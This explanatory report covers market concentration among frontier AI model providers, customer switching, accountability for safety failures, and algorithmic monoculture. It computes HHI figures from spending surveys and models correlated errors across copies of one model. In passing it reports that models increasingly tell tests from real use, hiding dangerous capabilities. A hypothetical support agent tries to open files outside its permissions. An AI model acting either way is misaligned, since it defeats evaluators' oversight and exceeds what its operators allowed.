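# Concentration among frontier AI providers, customer switching, and accountability for safety failures

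## Providers, customers and what accountability means

A few companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and a very large number of businesses and programmers build on them. These businesses pay for access to a model much as they would for cloud storage, and many of them can switch to a rival model within weeks. Economists and political scientists have studied for decades how customers respond when a supplier fails them, and whether the risk of losing customers makes suppliers more careful. AI complicates the matter because some of the worst harms a model can cause fall on people who never bought anything from the company that trained it.

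A provider is a company that trains a model and sells access to it, and a customer is a programmer or business that builds on or works with that model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. General-purpose models can do many kinds of work, such as drafting letters, writing software and operating a computer. A model can stop being a frontier model because rival models improve, even if it hasn't changed.

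Providers usually keep frontier models on servers and let customers' software send requests to them through an application programming interface (API). The maker of an open-weight model instead publishes its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. A provider can correct or withdraw a model offered through an API but cannot recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

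"Provider" and "customer" are clearer terms than "developer", which is ambiguous. Many laws and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) use "developer" for the company that makes the model. In ordinary speech, a developer is a programmer, often one who works for the customer. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses "downstream developers" for people who build on someone else's model. A rule that "the developer" must pay for some harm could therefore apply to either the provider or the customer.

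### One support agent and the companies behind it

An online retailer might run a support agent, software that uses a model to write replies and to choose and carry out actions, such as looking up an order or paying a refund. The retailer doesn't train the model itself. It pays to use a provider's model through a cloud platform, which rents out computing power. It could also use a gateway, software that sends requests to any of several models through one interface.

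Suppose a shopper writes that a parcel never arrived. The retailer's software adds the order history, a list of the actions the agent can take, and a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the shopper does not see. It sends all of this with the shopper's message to the cloud platform. The platform runs the provider's model on its own machines and returns either a reply or a request for an action, such as a $60 refund. The retailer's software then pays the refund, or blocks it if it exceeds a limit the retailer's programmers set.

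The provider trains the model, the cloud company hosts it, the retailer builds and runs the agent, and the shopper uses the agent. The agent may harm the shopper by refusing a refund that the retailer owes, or harm the retailer by paying a fraudster at its expense. It may also harm someone who has never used it, for example by sending another shopper's address to a stranger.

The agent's conduct depends on more than the model. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model from an AI system, which combines one or more models with an interface, filters and connections to other software. They mention a case much like the retailer's, in which one company designs a customer-service chatbot and another company's model powers it. The provider's training shapes how the model tends to respond to a dishonest refund claim, and the retailer's software limits how much the agent can pay out without a person's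 approval.

Real supply chains are more complicated than this one. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) starts with 36 major model providers and uses public documents about their dealings with others to map about 9,700 organisations. Providers depend on chip makers and data suppliers, and also deal with investors, testing firms and public bodies. One firm often has several roles. For instance, the retailer's cloud host may also train its own models, and so compete with the provider whose model it hosts. The map relies on news articles, press releases and company blogs, so it leaves out private deals.

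Cen and colleagues warn that responsibility becomes fragmented when many organisations jointly produce a system. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains how this happens. A company in the chain may know of a risk and not disclose it, probably for commercial reasons, or it may not know that it has created one. A risk can also arise only from the way several companies' contributions interact, in which case it stays hidden until someone uses the finished system.

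Such an interaction can arise from system prompts. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in a chain can add its own prompt, often without the others knowing. An outside firm that helped build the retailer's agent might have told the model to settle complaints quickly, and the retailer might later tell it to keep shoppers happy. Neither instruction looks careless, but together they may produce an agent that pays almost anyone who asks, and neither company can see the whole cause. Researchers use the term "accountability horizon" for this limit on how far an organisation can see along its supply chain.

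*No One to Blame* (2026) observes that each boundary between companies is an opportunity to shift blame. Assigning responsibility becomes harder when an agent starts other agents, because the chain of causes can grow faster than anyone can trace it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. This rule seems fair, but it requires the information that boundaries between companies tend to hide.

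### What accountability consists of

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by Bovens about European government, defines accountability more narrowly than the good conduct people often use the word to mean. An actor is accountable only if it has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum may be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a single person. Publishing a long safety document makes a company transparent but does not by itself meet this definition, because nobody in particular has to examine the document or question the company.

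Applying this to the retailer's agent means asking who answers to whom, for what, on what information and with what consequence. Suppose the agent has disclosed the addresses of several hundred shoppers. The retailer might have to answer to a data protection authority for its handling of personal data. Its own logs would be evidence, and it could be fined. The provider's position is much less clear. The retailer can ask for an explanation, but the contract may not require the provider to give one, and the provider keeps the records of how it trained and tested the model. The shoppers have no dealings with the provider.

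Bovens discusses the problem of many hands, the difficulty of finding out who contributed what to an outcome that many people produced. Within one organisation, a forum can avoid this problem by holding the whole organisation to account, without first settling which employee did what. A supply chain has no single organisation to hold to account, because the provider, the cloud company and the retailer are separate firms, and each can say that another made the decisive mistake.

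Under this definition, consequences can be informal, and they need not come from the forum that passes judgement. An ombudsman may expose mismanagement and leave parliament to act on it. Similarly, a testing laboratory could report that an AI model is dangerous, and customers could then penalise the provider by leaving. Market discipline is the pressure on a provider's conduct that comes from the prospect of losing or gaining customers.

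Market discipline alone falls short of accountability in this sense. Bovens treats financial incentives as a means of control rather than accountability, because an incentive can change what an organisation does without making it explain anything. He also doubted whether the client groups and panels that follow public agencies amounted to full accountability, since they often could not judge or sanction. By contrast, an AI provider's customers can impose a sanction by taking their money elsewhere, but they may lack a right to an explanation.

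A sanction on the provider also differs from a remedy for the person harmed. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish between recourse (halting a harm), repair (correcting it), reparation (compensating for it) and prevention (averting it). If the retailer changes provider after the leak, it may halt further leaks, but shoppers whose addresses are already out get neither correction nor compensation.

### Reliability failures and safety failures

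Customers notice some failures much sooner than others. A reliability failure is an outage or a decline in the quality of a model's output. If the model stops responding, the retailer's queue of unanswered complaints starts to grow at once. If an update makes the agent misread return requests, the retailer will probably notice in its refund figures before long. The retailer bears much of the cost and has good reason to press the provider or to leave.

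A safety failure occurs when a model takes an unauthorised action or helps someone misuse it. Suppose a retailer uses a model in an agent that answers questions about parcels, and someone else uses the same model to write software that breaks into a hospital's records. The retailer's agent still works as well as before. Economists call this kind of cost an externality because it falls on people outside the transaction. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A retailer using such a model cannot tell whether the safeguards work, and would notice them only if they blocked a harmless request.

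Bengio and colleagues instead group the risks by the cause of the harm. They separate malicious use from malfunctions, which include both unreliable output and loss of human control over a system. For a question about customer pressure, it is more useful to group risks by who feels the harm. The distinction between reliability and safety roughly does this, with exceptions in both directions. An agent deleting the retailer's order records without permission is a safety failure that the retailer feels immediately, while a wrong answer about a refund deadline is a reliability failure that may harm only the shopper.

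Safety is also harder for a customer to check. The retailer can time the model's responses and compare its answers with a rival's, but it cannot easily find out what the model would do in rare circumstances or for a user with bad intentions. Specialists struggle with this too. Bengio and colleagues note that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

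### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways customers can respond when a supplier's quality declines. They can leave for another supplier, which he called exit, or stay and press the supplier to change, which he called voice. Economists had mostly thought about exit, but Hirschman argued that buyers who suspect a carmaker of selling dangerous vehicles can also join together and demand safer ones. Loyalty makes customers more likely to stay and complain instead of leaving.

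A retailer uses exit when it moves its support agent to another provider, and voice when it reports a fault, asks to see safety tests or bargains for a right of inspection. Exit gives the provider less information than voice. *Models of Man and Models of Policy*, a discussion of Hirschman's scheme, describes exit as a possibly ambiguous signal, since a firm may not learn from it what its customers disliked. Without a complaint, a provider that sees the retailer's spending fall may not know whether the cause was the price, the speed or the leaked addresses.

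Exit can also weaken voice, because the customers who watch quality most closely are often both the first to leave and the ones whose complaints would have had the most effect. Hirschman came to this idea through the Nigerian railways, which performed badly even though lorries competed with them over long distances. The shippers who might have forced an improvement had switched to lorries, and public money could replace the revenue they took with them, so competition put too little pressure on the railways to make them improve.

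Something similar could happen with AI. A retailer's engineers might log every action their AI agent takes and notice that it has tried to open files outside its permissions. A team that careful may well have built its software so that it can change models quickly. If the retailer switches without reporting the problem, the provider loses the customer best able to describe the fault, while less attentive customers keep using the same model.

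Hirschman thought that exit could strengthen voice as well as weaken it. When customers can easily leave, they are less inclined to complain, but the complaints they do make carry more weight because they could credibly leave. Which effect is stronger will vary from market to market. In *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) modelled voice as part of a continuing relationship between a firm and its consumers and concluded that it is more likely to emerge in concentrated markets. They tested the model on tweets to major US airlines and found that the number of tweets rose when service got worse. If the result carries over to AI, a market with few providers might be fairly favourable to voice. But passengers who complain about a late flight are complaining about their own delay, so the airline evidence bears on reliability much more than on safety.

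Organizations can respond to public pressure even when few people switch or complain. Authorities in the Netherlands and the UK put inspection reports on individual schools online. Bovens found little evidence that many parents changed schools or complained because of the reports, yet school principals increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. Similarly, an AI provider might become more careful because it could lose customers, even before any leave.

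Easy switching among a few AI providers may not make them accountable for safety. Customers can clearly punish a provider by leaving, but only where a comparable provider is available to take the work, and it is much less clear that they would leave over harm to somebody else.

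## How concentrated the supply of frontier models is

How much choice a dissatisfied customer has depends on how many providers there are and how unequal they are in size. Economists often describe both with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). The second name belongs to the same Albert Hirschman who wrote about exit and voice, and who devised a version of the index in the 1940s. To calculate it, one squares each seller's percentage share of the market and adds up the results:

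HHI = s₁² + s₂² + ... + sₙ²

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of sellers' percentage market shares, a monopoly scores 10,000 (100²) and ten equal sellers score 1,000. If one of the ten grew to 91% of the market and the other nine shrank to 1% each, the index would rise to 8,290, though there would still be ten sellers.

### A worked example

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, estimates how US businesses divide their spending on model APIs. Its report *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) put Anthropic's share for 2025 at 40%, OpenAI's at 27% and Google's at 21%. That left 12% for Meta, Cohere, Mistral and many smaller companies. The table below assumes that Meta had 8 of those 12 percentage points.

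| Provider | Share of spending (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | 1,600 |
| OpenAI | 27 | 729 |
| Google | 21 | 441 |
| Meta (assumed) | 8 | 64 |
| All others | 4 | 16 at most |
| **HHI** | | **about 2,840** |

The assumption about Meta has little effect on the index, which would be 2,914 if a single company had the whole 12% and about 2,770 if hundreds of tiny companies shared it. A score of 2,840 corresponds to a market with about three and a half sellers of equal size (10,000 divided by 2,840).

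The merger guidelines that US antitrust agencies issued in 2023 treat a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is above 1,800. Their 2010 guidelines set the threshold at 2,500, and the estimate for AI is above both. The agencies use these thresholds to judge mergers, and merely selling in a market that exceeds them is not illegal.

Concentration was about as high in 2023 as in 2025, though a different company led. Tully and colleagues put OpenAI's 2023 share at 50%, Anthropic's at 12% and Google's at 7%. Those three shares alone contribute 2,693 points to the index. The other 31% would have added about 240 points if four companies had split it equally. Over the next two years OpenAI lost almost half its share, which cut its contribution by 1,771 points, but Anthropic's and Google's combined contribution rose by 1,848, so the index barely changed.

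Concentration may have dipped in between. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes Menlo's figures for 2024, which put OpenAI at 34% and Anthropic at 24%. Those two shares contribute only 1,732 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, so the total depends heavily on how other companies divided the remaining 42%. Either way, customers in 2025 had a different market leader but not many more large providers to choose from.

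### Why the surveys disagree about who leads

Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in the result. Its spending figures are also estimates from a survey rather than totals from invoices. In November 2025, a research firm asked 495 people who make decisions about AI at US companies what share of their AI work ran on each model. Tully and colleagues weighted the answers by the size of each company's AI operations and checked them against published financial figures where these existed.

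The choice between usage and spending can matter a good deal. A smaller survey by Menlo Ventures (2025), conducted a few months earlier, measured only usage among about 150 technical leaders. Anthropic had 32%, OpenAI 25%, Google 20%, Meta 9% and the Chinese company DeepSeek 1%. These shares give an index between 2,130 and 2,300. Real growth at Anthropic and Google may explain part of the gap between this and 2,840, but the different measure and sample probably explain some of it.

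Andreessen Horowitz, another venture capital firm, found a different leader when it surveyed 100 senior executives at very large companies around the world (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*). Of these companies, 78% regularly used OpenAI's models and 44% regularly used Anthropic's, and OpenAI received about 56% of the spending. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI, so each firm's survey put the company it had invested in first.

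Much of the difference comes from the samples. Wang and colleagues left out AI coding startups, and Anthropic is strongest in programming. They also surveyed only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, many of which had adopted OpenAI's models early for chatbots and customer support and kept using them. The research firm that ran the survey picked participants from its own database instead of sampling at random, so companies advanced in AI may be overrepresented.

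Both surveys show a concentrated market. A 56% share adds 3,136 points to the concentration index, even without counting Anthropic or Google. If Wang and colleagues are right that OpenAI leads, the market is more concentrated than Menlo's figures suggest.

### Adoption shares and why they cannot go into the index

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, has a more direct source in anonymised payments from more than 70,000 US businesses (Ramp, *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*). *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), a newsletter by Ramp's lead economist, reports that in October 2026, 44.8% of these businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

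These figures are adoption rates, not market shares. Only 56.8% of the businesses paid for any AI, but the rates for Anthropic (44.8%) and OpenAI (40.6%) add up to 85.4%. At least 28.6% of the businesses, or nearly two thirds of Anthropic's customers in the data, must therefore have paid both companies. The HHI needs shares of a single total, such as spending, with each dollar counted for only one company. If every business paid both companies, squaring the adoption rates would give 20,000, twice the score of a monopoly.

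Adoption rates also count a firm that buys one subscription the same as a firm that spends millions, so a provider with fewer but heavier customers will lead in spending before it leads in adoption. This helps explain why Anthropic led in Menlo's data by mid-2025 but, as Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported, did not pass OpenAI in Ramp's data until April 2026.

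Ramp's data cover only American businesses that chose to use Ramp, which may be younger and keener on technology than most. A business that buys Anthropic's models through its Amazon account pays Amazon, and a card or bill record may not show what it bought. Late transactions also change the results. In *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), Ramp raised its July estimate of monthly AI spending per employee among the top 1% of firms from about $7,400 to $8,000, and warned that figures for so small a group are volatile.

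Records of actual traffic, collected by software that sits between customers and models, are a third kind of evidence. Langfuse (2025), which sells tools for monitoring AI applications, counted activity at more than 20,000 organisations. In September 2025 OpenAI's share was 55.3%, Google's 13.1% and Anthropic's 7.3%, almost the reverse of what Menlo found two months later. The count covers only the applications that Langfuse's customers choose to monitor, and probably little of the work programmers do with ready-made coding tools. It also leaves out organisations that run Langfuse's software on their own machines. The gateways OpenRouter and Vercel likewise record only the requests that pass through them, and their customers are likely to be those who most want to try several models.

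Concentration can also be estimated from the providers' revenue, as analysts at Counterpoint Research do. This avoids relying on who answers a survey, but companies count revenue differently. When a business buys $100 of Anthropic's service through a cloud platform, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the platform's cut as a marketing expense. That cut was about 16% in 2025, according to *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), a Reuters analysis carried by Business Standard. A company that recorded only what it kept would report $84 for the same sale. OpenAI has told investors that the method inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars, and Anthropic has replied that it follows established accounting practice. Anyone comparing the two companies' revenues would have to adjust for this difference.

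### Where the market begins and ends

The HHI also depends on which products are counted in the market, and a narrower market can look more concentrated. For programming alone, Tully and colleagues put Anthropic's share at 54% and OpenAI's at 21%, so the HHI is at least 3,357. A software company that needs good code has fewer strong alternatives than a retailer that needs polite replies to customers about deliveries.

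The leader can change when the market is defined more broadly. Okta (2026), which manages workplace logins, found that Anthropic had passed OpenAI in business accounts in March 2026. But Anthropic had fewer than half as many accounts as Microsoft 365, an office suite with AI features, and less than a tenth as many monthly users. Wang and colleagues also found Microsoft ahead in workplace chat and coding assistants among large companies. Microsoft's assistants have relied heavily on OpenAI's models, so a business comparing AI products may not realize that more than one of them runs on the same provider's model.

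The hardest question about the market's boundary is whether open-weight models count as substitutes for the leading closed models. If they do, customers have many more options. Businesses have not used them much so far. Tully and colleagues estimated that their share among large companies fell from 19% in 2024 to 11% in 2025, with Chinese models making up about 1% of all API use. Startups were more eager to use them. Airbnb relied heavily on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, for features its users see.

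Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) examines the same question through payments to model-serving platforms, which give access to hundreds of models, including many open-weight ones. Of the businesses that spent money on AI, 5.8% used such a platform in June 2026 and 6.4% did in August. Most of these businesses had not left the large providers, since 96.4% of them also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. They spent a median of $248 per employee on AI that month, compared with $10.59 for AI-spending businesses in general.

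This measure can overstate or understate the use of open-weight models. The platforms also sell closed models, so some of their customers may not use open-weight models, as Ramp acknowledges. A company that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers pays no platform, so it isn't counted.

Open-weight models may also be used more than their share of spending suggests. Providers bill by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, and prices differ widely. If open-weight models processed half of all tokens at a tenth of the price, they would receive about 9% of the money. Shares of tokens and spending also differ among closed models. In late summer 2026, the most advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic processed 45% of the tokens in Ramp's data. According to Kharazian, such models accounted for 69.5% of the spending in October, though by then the group included a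 newer OpenAI model.

Spending shows which providers earn the money and so have the most to lose when customers leave. Token counts are a better guide to where the work gets done, although they count a token used to sort emails the same as one used to design a drug. Customers who need a frontier model may not be able to substitute an open-weight model that trails the best by months, even if it processes many tokens for others. Menlo's mid-2025 survey put the gap at nine to twelve months.

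Market share figures that count an open-weight model as a single seller's product also overstate its developer's control. Any company with enough hardware can offer Meta's Llama, so Meta can't raise its price or shut it off the way Anthropic can with its own models.

Open-weight models can put pressure on prices even with a small market share. Ramp observed in mid-2026 that the large American providers had not yet made broad price cuts, which suggested that cheaper rivals weren't hurting them. Then, in late July, OpenAI cut the prices of two models by up to 80%. According to the website Freedom Bunker, this came three days after the Chinese company Moonshot released the parameters of a strong new model. The timing does not prove that one caused the other. Still, the average price per million tokens in Ramp's data fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 by late summer, so a few large sellers were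 clearly competing on price, which is the easiest thing for customers to compare.

### Why there are so few sellers

Training a frontier model costs about the same however many customers use it. A provider that spends $1 billion on training must recover $1 million from each customer if it has 1,000 customers, but only $100,000 if it has 10,000. The larger provider can therefore charge less or spend more on its next model. A newcomer has to match the larger provider's quality before it has enough customers to pay for the training.

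Anthropic had an operating loss of $8.06 billion on revenue of $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), which draws on the document Anthropic filed before offering shares to the public. In the first half of 2026, computing and infrastructure cost it $8.95 billion, or 55% of revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026). That figure covers both training models and running them for customers, so it doesn't measure the cost of entering the market, though a newcomer would need to do both.

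Providers must also reserve computing capacity years ahead, before they know how much customers will use. Anthropic had about $895 billion in computing commitments by the end of September 2026, with $69.8 billion due within a year, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. Its revenue for the previous quarter was $16.96 billion, and a full year at that rate would not quite cover the $69.8 billion. Few companies could persuade investors to take such a risk, and rivals can't buy the capacity Anthropic has reserved.

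Scarce talent is probably a barrier too, though it is harder to measure. Anthropic has told investors that it will spend some of the money from its share sale on hiring and keeping skilled employees, so companies with little money will tend to lack researchers too.

A provider also has to reach customers. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 65% of large companies preferred to buy AI from suppliers they already used when they could, because they trusted those suppliers and the products fitted their existing systems. A new provider can reach such companies by selling through a cloud platform with thousands of business accounts. Anthropic did so, and the share of its revenue coming through cloud platforms rose from 11% in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026.

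These barriers don't keep everyone out. SpaceXAI's share of paying businesses in Ramp's data rose by 2.2 percentage points in October 2026, and Kharazian expects the company to turn the contest between OpenAI and Anthropic into a three-way race, citing its coding product and its "immense compute advantage". Almost no startup could afford that much computing power. If Kharazian is right, customers will have one more large provider, which would lower the HHI but leave the market concentrated, since three companies with 30% each would give an HHI of at least 2,700.

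### The suppliers that providers share

The index treats OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as separate companies, but they depend on many of the same suppliers and partly on each other. Most of the advanced chips they use are made by one manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), even when different firms design them. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that any restriction on chip supplies from Taiwan would harm its business. Such a restriction would hit its rivals at the same time, so customers could not escape the shortage by switching providers.

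The cloud companies are involved at almost every level of the supply of frontier models. Anthropic must pay Google at least $114.5 billion for computing power by the end of 2033, even if it doesn't use the capacity. It owes Amazon $110 billion by the end of 2036, and Microsoft $44.9 billion, according to *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Hindustan Times. The same three companies sell Anthropic's models to their own customers, collect the payments and keep a fee. They also train or sell competing models. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and holds roughly 9% of it. Google has also invested heavily in Anthropic, and Microsoft has been a major investor in OpenAI since 2019.

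Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that the cloud companies that sell its models have power over it. They can see its prices and contract terms, and they could favour their own models when promoting products or allocating computing power. A business that switches from Google's model to Anthropic's might still buy it through Google's cloud, where Anthropic runs it on chips that Google designed. Google would then still earn a fee from that business.

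Ownership could make the market more concentrated than the index shows. If Google owned Anthropic outright, then by Menlo's figures the combined company would receive 61% of spending, and the HHI would rise by 1,680 points (twice 40 times 21), to about 4,500. The actual ties are much weaker. Anthropic's seven founders will hold 50.1% of the general voting power after the share sale, and according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the holders of its non-voting shares are mainly strategic business partners. But an investor without votes still gains when Anthropic does well, so it has less reason to compete hard with Anthropic for customers. A supplier of computing power also has influence that does not depend on shares.

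Anthropic leases computing power from a competitor, SpaceX, the company behind SpaceXAI. The deal runs through 2029, but Muppidi and Hirsch note in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that the lease can end from 2027 with 90 days' notice.

### A few buyers bring in most of the money

AI spending is also concentrated among a small share of customers. Kharazian reports that 1% of the businesses in Ramp's data account for 80% of the group's spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. In October 2026, the top 1% of firms spent a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with $16.32 for the median firm. The heaviest spenders are mostly venture-funded technology, finance and technical services companies, so a fall in venture funding could make many of them cut back at once.

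The 80% figure describes Ramp's customers, not the two providers' whole revenue. Anthropic's prospectus shows how much the company depends on its largest customers. Two customers each brought in 12% of its revenue in 2025. No customer exceeded 10% in the first nine months of 2026, but the five largest together still accounted for about 25%. Their share was 21% in the third quarter, according to the research firm Sacra (2026).

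Below those five is a much larger group of heavy spenders. Sacra reports that about 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each in the year to September 2026 and brought in 74% of Anthropic's revenue, while some 40 million smaller customers brought in the rest. Because these counts include individual subscribers, heavy spenders look like an even smaller share of customers than they do in Ramp's data on businesses. Freedom Bunker reports that YipitData, a market research firm, attributed only 46% of Anthropic's August revenue to its top 1% of customers. The two estimates can't describe the same population, so the general pattern of concentration is more reliable than any single percentage.

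The prospectus does not name the largest customers. Freedom Bunker guesses that the two from 2025 were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, coding tools that resell access to models within their own products. If so, one purchasing decision at Cursor could move many programmers' work from one provider to another, whatever they thought of the provider's conduct.

Many of Anthropic's biggest customers have no long-term contract and could reduce their spending or stop at any time. In the first nine months of 2026, the five largest paid an average of about $1.7 billion each. A provider would have to explain the loss of a customer that size to its investors, but it would probably not notice if a retailer moved its support agent elsewhere. A few large technology companies can therefore put the most pressure on a provider by threatening to leave, but they have their own reasons for choosing a model and may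 be far removed from the people it harms.

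## A few models in place of many workers

A large retailer that hands its customer support to an AI agent may replace 1,000 people with 1,000 copies of one model, all with the same parameters and system prompt. Other businesses that chose the same provider run copies of that model too. A handful of models then make decisions that once depended on the separate judgement of many people.

### Workers and copies compared

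Suppose a fraudster's story about a parcel stolen from a porch fools 1 in 100 support workers. A retailer with 1,000 workers employs about ten who would fall for it. The fraudster has to reach one of them, and a manager who notices the odd refunds can retrain or dismiss that worker. Now suppose the retailer replaces its workers with 1,000 copies of one model, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the story fools that model. The expected number of copies fooled is still ten, but the actual number will be close to either zero or 1,000. The retailer will probably lose nothing, but it may lose a great deal once other fraudsters hear about the story.

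| | 1,000 workers | 1,000 copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of judgement | Workers differ in background, experience and temperament | Copies differ by chance and by the text each one receives |
| Spread of errors | A bad habit usually stays with a few people | Every copy has the same fault |
| Whom to blame | The worker, a manager or the employer | The customer or the provider |
| What to dismiss | One worker | The whole fleet |
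| Who can refuse or report wrongdoing | Any worker | Usually all copies or none, depending on training |

A worker who leaks shoppers' addresses can lose her job, and she can tell an investigator what her manager told her to do. A copy of a model has no job or money to lose, so the blame passes to the retailer and the provider. These companies can better afford to pay compensation than a worker can, but each can blame the other.

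An employer who dismisses one bad worker keeps 999 others who know the job. A retailer can sometimes work around a model's fault by rewriting the system prompt or lowering the refund limit, but if the fault comes from training, only the provider can repair it. The retailer could instead replace every copy with a different model, but those copies will all share that model's own faults. It may therefore tolerate a fault in a model that it would not tolerate in a worker.

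### Counting independent judgements

The value of having many judges depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Let n be the number of judges and ρ (rho) the correlation between any two judges' errors. A correlation of 0 means that one judge's error is no guide to another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always err together. If each judge's error has variance σ², the average of all n judgements has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m fully independent judgements has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent judgements:

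m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 1,000 judges with a correlation of 0.01, the effective number is 1,000 divided by 10.99, or about 91. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 1,000 divided by 500.5, or about 2. Hiring more judges hardly helps in the second case, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

The formula assumes that all the judges are equally error-prone and that one value of ρ describes every pair, at least on average. It also leaves out bias that all the judges share on every question. If all 1,000 judges overestimate everything by 10%, so does their average, even when the rest of their errors are independent. The formula applies only when someone pools the judgements, by averaging or voting. A shopper whose complaint reaches only one worker or one copy gets one judgement either way.

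A correlation of 0.01 is probably too low for people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of human forecasters typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. At those levels, 1,000 people would be worth between three and ten independent judges. It also compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, models from three providers, on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so even an unlimited number of such models would be worth only 1.3 independent judges. People still have an advantage, but a much smaller one than 91 to 2.

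Copies of a single model vary a little because models usually choose their words partly at random. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separated this random variation from the error that a model makes consistently on a given question. When models made rough estimates of quantities, the random parts of two answers from the same model had almost no correlation (between −0.01 and 0.03). Averaging the answers of many copies therefore removes the random variation but leaves the consistent error. If a model tends to put a quantity at ten times its true value, averaging a thousand copies will give a very precise estimate that is still about ten times too high.

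### Algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's crops if every field grows the same variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, asked whether monoculture can do harm even without such a disaster.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either evaluator. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the second name on the same list, so a strong candidate whom the algorithm ranked too low misses out on both jobs. If the second firm had used its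 own evaluator, that person would have assessed her independently.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under certain conditions, each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it. This happens when the algorithm is only somewhat more accurate than the evaluators. With a nearly perfect algorithm, the gain in accuracy outweighs the loss of a second opinion.

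The loss may be small. In one example with three candidates, the average quality of hires was about 4% lower than with human evaluators. In another standard model of ranking errors, sharing the algorithm made no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture there seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare, but it left open how much harm monoculture does in other models.

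Average quality matters to employers, but a rejected applicant cares more about whether anyone else will hire her. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring this by dividing the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if the failures were unrelated. For instance, if three lenders each wrongly reject 20% of applicants and their errors are unrelated, all three would wrongly reject 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three wrongly reject 4%, the ratio is 5.

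The researchers trained sets of simple models on credit and census data. In some sets all the models learned from the same examples, and in others each learned from different examples drawn from the same source. Error rates were nearly the same either way, but with shared examples the errors generally fell more often on the same people. Checking only each model's accuracy would not have revealed this difference.

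Their tests of shared models gave mixed results. They expected classifiers built on one large general-purpose model to fail the same people more than classifiers trained from scratch, but with images they found the reverse. Failures overlapped more when they adapted the large model without changing any of its parameters than when they retrained them. Most customers who reach a frontier model through an API change only the prompt, so they are probably closer to the case with more overlap.

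Some of the same researchers later studied records of real hiring decisions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position compared their play with that of people already in the job. Of the applicants who tried ten positions, the models recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would predict. An applicant would need to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

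The researchers also looked at an earlier study that had sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms. The share of applicants whom every firm turned down was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is imperfect because researchers wrote those applications, while real applicants differ more in how well they suit any job. The pymetrics models were also simple classifiers, not language models, and a recommendation to reject wasn't always final. Still, different employers had commissioned these separate models for different jobs, and the models tended to reject the same people.

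### Whether several providers restore independence

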